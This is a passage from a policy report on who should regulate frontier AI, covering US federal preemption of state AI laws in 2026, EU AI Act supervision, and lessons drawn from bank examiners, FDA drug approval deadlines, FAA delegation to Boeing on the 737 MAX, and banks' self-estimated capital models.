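In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, voted to seek comment on a proposed statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the matter. The Justice Department has since folded the litigation task force into the new one described earlier, which took over its open cases and staff, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter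 AI Misuse*.

Persuasion worked better in Utah, where the White House had a friendly majority in the legislature and needed no legal power to stop a state AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable". It had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

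### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who, according to the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her. On 4 June 2026 they published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have stopped states from regulating model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

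On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states asked Congress to drop the preemption clause. The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They predicted that technology companies would use the clause to challenge many other kinds of state laws in court.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Section 9 of Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing of that risk, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses and people who use AI, their protections for children and their rules on what state governments buy. Office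 of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. The bill drops the earlier three-year limit, so its narrower preemption would be permanent.

In return, the bill would create federal duties of the same kind, overseen by a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need that official's agreement. This would put into law, with published procedures, a version of the power that Lutnick improvised against Anthropic in June.

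A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the secretary made it final. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar episode could end before a judge heard the developer's case. But the developer could demand a hearing within the department, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

Section 9 leaves three problems, one of which is timing. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework under the federal rules, but Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so state duties could lapse months before federal ones began. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked its sponsors to keep state laws in force until the replacements are ready.

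The federal duties also cover fewer companies than Section 9 does. They apply to developers that train models above 10^26 operations, whereas Section 9 defines an AI developer as almost anyone who builds or owns a model. If a company found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth as many operations, it would have no duties under the federal act, and a state could not order it to disclose the risk. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

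Section 9 also does not define "new," so a court might read it as covering only duties that states add after the bill becomes law. That reading would spare SB 53, even though the sponsors plainly meant to displace it.

The midterm elections in November changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Under the version she summarized on 19 November, federal law would set a floor for state protections instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text.

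A federal floor raises the question of which law is more protective. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 72 hours but only from the five largest companies, while the federal law allows 15 days but covers every company. Neither law is clearly stricter, so a judge would have to decide which one is more protective.

H.R. 9925, as introduced, is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Trump, who wants a single standard, could veto a law that set only a minimum standard. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or roughly 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted in favour. At a panel on 1 December, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

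### What each side gains

Developers gain the most from a single rulebook. Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, told the same panel that some state online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so. These requirements conflict, but they come from children's safety laws, which Section 9 would leave in place. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on one assumption. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have laws like SB 53.

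State laws also explain why developers now ask for a federal law. According to the theory of pre-emptive self-regulation, companies act voluntarily to avoid a law. Once California and New York had legislated, developers faced rules even if Congress did nothing, so a mild federal law that removed the state rules became attractive. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard. In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks outright for preemption.

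A single regulator also has drawbacks for developers, because a company that falls out with it has no other office to turn to, as Anthropic learned in June. But with many regulators, more officials could sue. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately for marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. They relied on ordinary laws against deceptive trade practices, which Section 9 would leave in force.

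State officials gain credit with voters. After the White House blocked his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. One primary cannot show that voters were rewarding him for the bill, but opposing the administration on AI clearly did not stop him from winning. Attorneys general have similar incentives. In September, 26 of them from both parties asked Congress for federal safety testing and a guarantee that states could still oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026). They wanted the federal government to do the expensive technical work while they kept the right to sue.

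Fiefia would divide the work similarly, leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keeping children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Voters see harm in those three areas, and officials can win cases there. An agency that feared blame would make the same choice. But Fiefia was willing to cover catastrophic risk in his own bill when nobody in Washington had taken it on, so his present position may simply reflect where he thinks the expertise belongs.

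The administration's claim is unusual because it seeks to stop states from regulating AI without taking over the job. Executive Order 14365 targets state rules, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims mandatory licensing. That combination suits an administration that wants fast growth and no responsibility for approving models. Members of Congress have a more familiar interest in protecting their committees' jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI for this reason.

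### How Europe divides the companies

The EU has a statute, the AI Act, so its institutions argue mostly about who applies it. The Act separates models from the systems built on them. Under Article 88, the Commission has exclusive power to supervise developers of general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities check AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

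Some companies, such as OpenAI with its GPT models and ChatGPT, make both the model and the system. The original Act let the AI Office supervise such systems but did not clearly exclude national authorities. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved more of this supervision to the EU level.

| What is supervised | Under the original AI Act | Under the Omnibus |
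|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The AI Office | The AI Office |
| A system whose maker also developed the model | The AI Office, with national authorities also involved | The AI Office alone, with exceptions |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | Mainly national authorities | The AI Office alone |
| A high-risk system from another company | National authorities | National authorities |

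The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, arguing that scattered supervision would be uneven and that one body should oversee the model and the product together. The member states' limited capacity supports this case. Many missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and few could have hired enough people to examine a frontier developer. Member states agreed to the principle, but in the Council, where their ministers negotiate, they sought exceptions for policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions, all areas in which governments have long guarded their own authority.

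Data protection authorities had wanted a larger role. They enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and work together through the European Data Protection Board. In a joint opinion in June 2021, the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, asked governments to name data protection authorities as the national AI supervisors. They said this would ensure "a more harmonized regulatory approach" and prevent contradictory enforcement. They also objected to the Commission's dominant role on the proposed European AI board, because they wanted a body "independent from any political influence". The Data Protection Board repeated its request in July 2024, citing its members' independence and experience in judging risks to fundamental rights.

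The data protection authorities' record supports part of the claim. In March 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks, then restored it with new privacy controls and age checks. But protecting personal data takes different skills from testing whether a model can break into a network. The authorities also had jurisdiction to lose, because another supervisor might reach its own conclusions about the data that developers use for training.

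Data protection authorities won part of the role they wanted. The EU AI Act has them, or equally independent bodies, supervise high-risk AI in policing, migration and justice. National governments could choose the supervisor for most other systems. Spain created a new agency, and Germany's government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, despite protests from the country's data protection authorities. Abbott found the same kind of divided settlement among professions.

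The objection about political influence still applies after the Omnibus. The Commission promotes European AI and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. A national authority with no part in trade talks might find it easier to fine an American company, though it would be less able to examine the company's models.

### Two examiners at the same bank

American banking has had overlapping state and federal supervisors for over a century, and it offers much better evidence than AI on the effects of overlap. A bank can get its charter from a state or the federal government. State-chartered banks have both a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

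Bank supervisors are normally hard to compare because they oversee different banks, so an agency that gives worse marks may be stricter or may have worse banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, avoids this problem by comparing supervisors of the same banks. Under federal law, state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable is set in advance, so neither the bank nor the examiners choose who comes when the bank is in trouble. Both sets of examiners use the CAMELS scale, which rates capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

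The researchers compared each bank with itself under the two kinds of examiner. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also upgraded more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades, so a bank might fall from 2 to 3 after a federal visit and return to 2 after the next state visit without having changed much. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits under federal examiners.

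A tough examiner is not necessarily right, so the researchers looked at later outcomes. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they had received in the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the evidence of leniency from the rotation, because it compares states that may differ in other ways.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested explanations for the gap. State examiners seemed to give more weight to local economic conditions, and differences in staff and resources mattered to some extent. The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. Examiners might go easy on a struggling bank out of concern for the town that depends on it, which could explain the result without corruption.

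### A regulator that its banks could leave

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency created in 1989, supervised savings institutions known as thrifts and was funded by the fees they paid. A lender could become a thrift or stop being one by changing its charter, so an institution that disliked its regulator could move to another and take its fees with it. Countrywide, then one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved to the office from other federal supervisors in March 2007.

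The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the office's largest client, Washington Mutual, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). The bank supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. From 2004 to 2008 the office's examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, yet the office gave it the second-best rating on a five-point scale until early 2008. The examiners found the problems, so lack of skill does not explain the weak response.

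The FDIC, a second federal body, would have had to pay depositors if Washington Mutual failed. It became worried about the bank but depended on the thrift office for access. The office resisted the FDIC's requests to examine the bank's loans and disputed the FDIC's lower rating. It cut its own rating to 4 only a week before the bank failed on 25 September 2008. Washington Mutual had about $300 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest of any bank in American history. Congress abolished the office in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010.

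This case involves one agency in an extraordinary crisis, and other supervisors with more secure funding also failed to foresee the crisis. It does not isolate the effect of fees as the rotation isolates leniency, but it does show how a supervisor with a financial reason to keep a client can obstruct another that has a reason to be strict.

### A safeguard or a gap?

Martin Landau defended overlap with an argument from engineering in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). An aircraft carries spare systems because independent parts rarely fail together. If two regulators each miss 30% of dangerous faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so together they catch 91%, compared with 70% for one alone.

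The legal scholar William Buzbee drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). He argued that when several bodies could deal with a problem and none is clearly responsible, each has a reason to leave it to the others. A regulator that acts bears the whole burden but shares the credit, and citizens do not know whom to blame for inaction. He compared this with a common pasture that nobody looks after, and used urban sprawl as an example.

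The two theories differ on effort. If the two regulators in the example each relax and catch only 40% of faults, together they catch 1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%, which is worse than one diligent regulator. Overlap helps only if each still catches more than about 45%. Ting modelled this problem in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). He found that having several agencies helps a legislature most when their aims differ from the legislature's, and that if even one agency shares the legislature's aims, the presence of the others may lead that agency to do less.

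Landau's theory fits the banking evidence better. Federal examiners did not relax even though state examiners would come the next year, and they caught problems that state examiners marked down less often. Washington Mutual also had an attentive second supervisor, but that supervisor could not get access to the bank. European privacy law offers a similar case. Ireland's data protection authority leads many investigations of American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board ordered changes, and the final fine, in September 2021, was €225 million.

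State AI legislation gives Buzbee's theory some support. Only three states have passed frontier laws, and the other 47 can read the safety frameworks that California makes developers publish, without having to pay for any enforcement themselves. But his theory also suggests that California would wait for the federal government to act, which it did not do. A state that has unusual expertise, and where most of the companies are based, probably receives enough of the credit to make acting worthwhile.

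The banking results do not transfer neatly to AI. State and federal bank examiners used the same rating scale and took turns on a schedule that assigned each visit to one of them, so neither could assume the other would do it. State and federal AI officials have no such schedule.

AI may also differ from banking in which level of government is more lenient. State bank examiners were softer than federal ones because they worried about the local economy. In AI, federal officials have treated the industry's growth as a matter of national interest, while California, which has the most local jobs at stake, legislated first. If concern for growth makes regulators lenient, preemption would currently give control to the more lenient level of government, whereas in banking it would have given control to the stricter one. A different president could reverse this, and a permanent federal ceiling on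 state rules would remain after the current president leaves office.

The largest difference is access, since both bank examiners could open the loan files. State and federal officials who receive the same safety report from a developer are not independent in Landau's sense, because they share its omissions. Suppose the report leaves out 40% of the dangerous faults and each reader notices 70% of those it contains. One reader catches 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the faults, two catch about 55%, and adding more readers can never raise the total above 60%. A single regulator with access to the developer's logs could catch more than all of them together.

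Under the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, though this would produce no new information. They would have a larger role in enforcement, because they could sue developers that broke the federal rules. The US attorney general could join a state's case, and a federal suit over the same violations would put the state's on hold. But if the federal government did nothing, a state could proceed alone without needing permission, which the FDIC needed but lacked at Washington Mutual.

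## What happened when regulators kept approval, or let industry do it?

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and banks all rely on evidence that companies produce, but they differ in how much of the judging they do themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether each new drug may go on sale. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees certify much of a new design on its behalf. Since the mid-2000s, bank supervisors in many countries have let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and those estimates determine how much capital the banks must hold.

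### How the FDA came to approve medicines

Before 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without showing anyone that it was safe. In 1937 a manufacturer dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the company could start selling.

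In 1960 a company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed the application, thought the safety evidence was poor. A drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so she repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. While she was still objecting, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and it replaced automatic approval with a requirement, still in force, that the FDA explicitly approve each new drug.

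FDA officials seem to have wanted this power. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Daniel Carpenter argues that they were already judging effectiveness and asking for staged trials before 1962, so Congress partly wrote existing practice into law. An agency that mainly feared blame would have resisted the change. Thalidomide helps explain why the FDA did not. An agency usually gets little credit for refusing a product because nobody sees the harm it prevented, but Americans could see the harm thalidomide had done to children in other countries.

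Reviews then grew longer. According to the Harvard Gazette (2008), the FDA approved most new drugs within a few months in the 1950s but added steps after thalidomide and other failures. By the 1980s, critics also blamed the agency for delay. AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

### Fees and deadlines

Drug companies and patient groups wanted quicker decisions, and the FDA wanted more reviewers. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) describes the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 as a bargain. Companies paid fees that the agency could spend on staff. In return, the FDA agreed to decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was initially 12 months for standard drugs and six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement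 on existing treatments. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard deadline to ten months.

The fees paid for faster reviews and a larger skilled staff. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. By 2008, companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

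The 1992 law rewarded the FDA for deciding on time, not for approving drugs. The agency keeps a company's fee whatever it decides, but missing the deadlines could cost it tens of millions of dollars. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Critics argued that the law made the FDA too dependent on drug companies' money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

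In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the last-minute approvals were two to three times more likely to leave the market because of safety concerns. They were also two to seven times more likely to receive a new "black box" warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label.

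The FDA could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at its drug centre, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, the comparison group was small and perhaps unusual, since it would contain the easiest cases, approved early, and the hardest, approved late. Carpenter's team revised its data in July 2008 and still found a link.

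Carpenter's longer study with Chattopadhyay and others covered 1,034 drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, the researchers estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug still waiting. The table gives some of their estimates for standard drugs, relative to a common baseline of 1.

| Month of review | Before the fee law | 12-month deadline (1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
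|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 7.77 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 11.70 | 3.80 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 1.79 |

Under the 12-month deadline, a waiting drug was almost eight times as likely to be approved in month 12 as in month 14. When Congress moved the deadline to month 10, the peak moved too. Priority drugs had a similar peak in their sixth month, which they did not have before the fee law. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines, because diseases and drugs did not change in a way that would move the peak by two months.

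The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but it is still unclear whether they made its decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. They suggest that officials running out of time gave too little thought to labels and risk management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had already disputed the 2008 study on the agency's behalf, so both sides were defending earlier work.

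Observers also disagreed about whether the FDA had become too soft on industry. Writing in the *New York Review of Books*, Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, criticised Carpenter's account of the agency. Carpenter replied in an exchange of letters there that new leaders had reopened old approvals of medical devices and that warning letters about consumer advertising had more than doubled since 2008. These are signs of activity under one set of leaders, but they do not settle whether two decades of fees had weakened the agency.

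The FDA was less willing to share its work with outsiders. Since 1997, American law has let accredited private reviewers assess many lower-risk medical devices and send the agency a recommendation, while the FDA keeps the final decision. Few manufacturers have used this route, partly because FDA staff often repeated the outside review, so a manufacturer could pay for one assessment and then wait for another. In an agreement with industry that took effect in late 2017, the agency committed to working towards ending routine repeat reviews. Its staff may have been protecting their own role, or they may have had good reason to doubt reviewers whom the manufacturer chose and paid.

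### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the FAA's finding that a design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer first agrees with the agency on which rules apply, then writes plans for showing that each part of the aircraft complies. The FAA keeps some of the checks and delegates others to the manufacturer. Company employees known as authorized representatives examine the tests and calculations and certify compliance on the FAA's behalf. The agency issues the certificate based on its own checks and theirs.

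The FAA has good reasons to delegate. A manufacturer's engineers know the design better than anyone else, and the FAA would need a far larger staff to check every component itself. It has delegated for decades, and flying became much safer during that time.

In 2005 the FAA gave manufacturers more authority under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The agency had previously appointed individual engineers, who dealt with its staff directly. Under the new programme, a company such as Boeing ran its own certification unit and managed the people in it. Industry and Congress both wanted more delegation, and in October 2018 Congress passed a law telling the FAA to use it more fully.

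In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA had certified the aircraft two years before the second crash, as the twelfth derivative of a design from 1967.

In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger, repositioned engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. The software relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air, so a single broken part could set it off.

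The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how knowledge of this danger stayed inside Boeing. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

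In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger MCAS, and in 2016 a representative raised concerns about repeated activations. Boeing did not adequately address these concerns, and the FAA did not hear about the 2016 concerns.

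In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail farther at low speed. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing's representatives were skilled enough to notice the problem, but they worked for the company and did not pass their concerns on. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt "undue pressure", and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. Similarly, the examiners at Washington Mutual recorded hundreds of deficiencies that their agency failed to act on.

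An agency can keep skilled staff and still fail to use their expertise. According to the House Transportation Committee, FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists in favour of Boeing in several cases, including one about the 787's lightning protection. In a draft staff survey from 2020, 54% of respondents in the certification service said the FAA did not delegate appropriately, and 56% believed outside influence was affecting safety.

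The FAA's penalties were small too. By 2015 it had 13 open enforcement investigations into Boeing, which it settled for $12 million, with the threat of up to $24 million more. The initial payment was about 0.015% of Boeing's gross profits over roughly the period of the violations, which exceeded $80 billion.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff examined only Boeing's use of delegation, and they accepted that some of the representatives' omissions broke no rule. But the committee's account is hard to dismiss as party politics, because the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, had found a similar failure in 2014. The Board concluded that Boeing had not considered the worst effects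 of a battery fire on the 787 and that the FAA had missed the omission.

### What Congress took back

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now approves authorized representatives individually, and the government can fine manufacturers' managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that can move the flight controls without the pilot's command. For the most critical new features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the checking of those features.

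The Act kept delegation, so manufacturers' employees still certify much of each new design. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the Act found that Boeing's representatives were more independent than before, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoffs.

The FAA also took back a later step from Boeing, issuing the certificate that clears each finished aircraft to fly. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel then blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks.

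Alternating inspection weeks with Boeing saves the FAA some work and lets it test Boeing's checks. If FAA inspectors find many more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, the agency will have reason to doubt those checks. Economists used the same kind of rotation to discover that state bank examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

### Banks that measured their own risk

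A bank funds part of its lending with capital, its shareholders' money, so that shareholders bear the first losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for how much capital banks need. Its original rules required capital equal to 8% of a loan to almost any company. This encouraged banks to lend to riskier companies, whose loans earned higher interest but required no more capital.

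In 2004 the Basel Committee agreed to let banks use their own models if their supervisors approved them. A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula converts this into a capital requirement. For a typical loan to a large company, the requirement is about 9.2% of the loan if the estimate is 2%, and about 7.4% if it is 1%. A bank with €100 million of such loans therefore needs about €1.8 million less capital if it reports 1% when the true probability is 2%.

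Large banks had the data and staff to build these models. Supervisors had good reasons to accept them, since banks know their borrowers and a single official formula cannot fit every loan. But this meant that each bank supplied the number that determined how strict its own rules would be.

In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) examined the results with data on individual loans in Germany. German banks moved to using their own models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under those models with loans under the standard rules. An earlier version, which the European Central Bank published in 2016, contains the main figures. The banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. Loans under the models also had higher default and loss rates than loans under the standard rules, even though the models rated them as less risky.

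Honest modelling mistakes could explain any one of these results, but are unlikely to explain all of them. The financial crisis began soon after Germany adopted the new approach, but it affected borrowers under both sets of rules. Banks charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Behn and colleagues also found more underreporting at banks that gained more from it.

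The reform also favoured large banks over small ones, and total credit risk rose, contrary to its purpose. *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, a review by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), adds that banks had less room to exploit their models when their supervisors were more distant from them. The review favours simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which sets capital as a share of everything the bank owns, whatever the risk. A leverage ratio is hard to manipulate, but on its own it would bring back the old incentive to choose the riskiest loans.

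Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank sent inspectors to check the models at 65 banks more closely. As a result, the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors calculate capital requirements, rose by about €275 billion, or 12%. So supervisors could find much of the understatement once they sent enough skilled people to look, but they did this about a decade after Germany had adopted the models.

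In 2017 the Basel Committee also decided to limit how much a bank can gain from using its own risk models. Once the rule is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure the standard rules give. If the standard rules give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. This lets supervisors use the information in the models without relying on them completely.

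### What carries over to AI testing

Some critics of approval by a regulator think the informal American system for AI is worse. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes FDA-style approval for AI because he expects it to lead to regulatory capture and political favouritism. But in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026), he argues that the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds through an established process. By contrast, when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, nobody outside knew which standard they had failed or what would make them safe to release.

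The history of drug regulation supports Londoño's argument about procedure. His case against the White House's testing programme is weaker, because the restrictions came from export controls before the programme began. He also says the FDA can impose extra reviews for political reasons, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that its process guarantees fairness.

The FDA's deadlines are a closer guide to the proposals for AI. From 1938 to 1962, American drug companies could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object by a deadline, much like the automatic release in OpenAI's blueprint. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, got around this only because she could reject an application as incomplete. An AI tester without that power would have no way to delay an automatic release.

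Even if Congress removed the automatic release, it could still face the problem that Carpenter and colleagues identified, because a tester whose funding depended on speed would also be tempted to hurry. The pressure would probably be greater than in medicine, because developers release new models every few months and a ten-month review could outlast a model's time as a company's best product.

CAISI is also far smaller than the FDA's drug centre. It needs fewer people because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but it still needs enough experts to question a developer's results. The FAA's experience suggests that those experts also need managers who will back them.

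The regulators differ most in how well they can measure failure. Airlines record every flight, so the FAA can calculate the accident rate per flight. After the Lion Air crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Despite this estimate, the FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. It grounded the MAX only after a second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

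AI regulators don't have such an estimate. They can count incidents, but nobody knows how many people have tried to misuse a model and failed. Small tests also miss rare failures. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 5% chance of showing no harm (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). Drug researchers can at least recruit patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. Testers of an AI model must guess what attackers will try, and attackers change their methods once they learn what works. A model that resists 3,000 attacks in a test could fail often after someone publishes a new trick.

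Banking suggests a partial remedy, because Behn and colleagues could detect the understated risk only by comparing banks' written predictions with later outcomes. AI developers could make similar predictions. A company might state that skilled outsiders will need at least 100 hours to get past a model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. If outsiders repeatedly do it in ten, a regulator would have evidence that the company understates its risks. This would work for failures that testers can produce often, but not for catastrophes that nobody can safely test.

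The White House Accord gives the government less control than aviation's system of delegation does. Boeing's representatives acted on behalf of the FAA, which could take away their powers. No government agency appoints the Accord's internal teams or can remove them, so they could face the same pressure as Boeing's representatives without having a formal duty to a regulator.

AI testers could also repeat the FAA's mistake over the MCAS redesign, when officials approved a change to the manual without knowing that the software had changed. A developer may train a model further or give it new tools after an outside evaluation. If the developer does not have to report such changes, the evaluator's findings may no longer apply to the model on sale.

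## Whom do outside auditors and evaluators answer to?

Boeing's representatives noticed the danger in MCAS, but Boeing employed them and influenced their pay. An outside auditor or evaluator has its own managers and can have other clients, but the company it checks may still control it through selection, payment, access and publication. A company that selects its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. If it also pays the auditor, it can hint that future work depends on a favorable report. If it controls access, it decides which records the auditor sees, for how long and with how much warning. If it controls publication, it can cut passages or withhold the whole report.

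An AI developer that hires and pays its own auditor may also choose when the audit takes place and whether to publish the report. Even an honest auditor may then see only what the developer has prepared for the audit, and the public may see only favorable reports.

### Auditors in Gujarat

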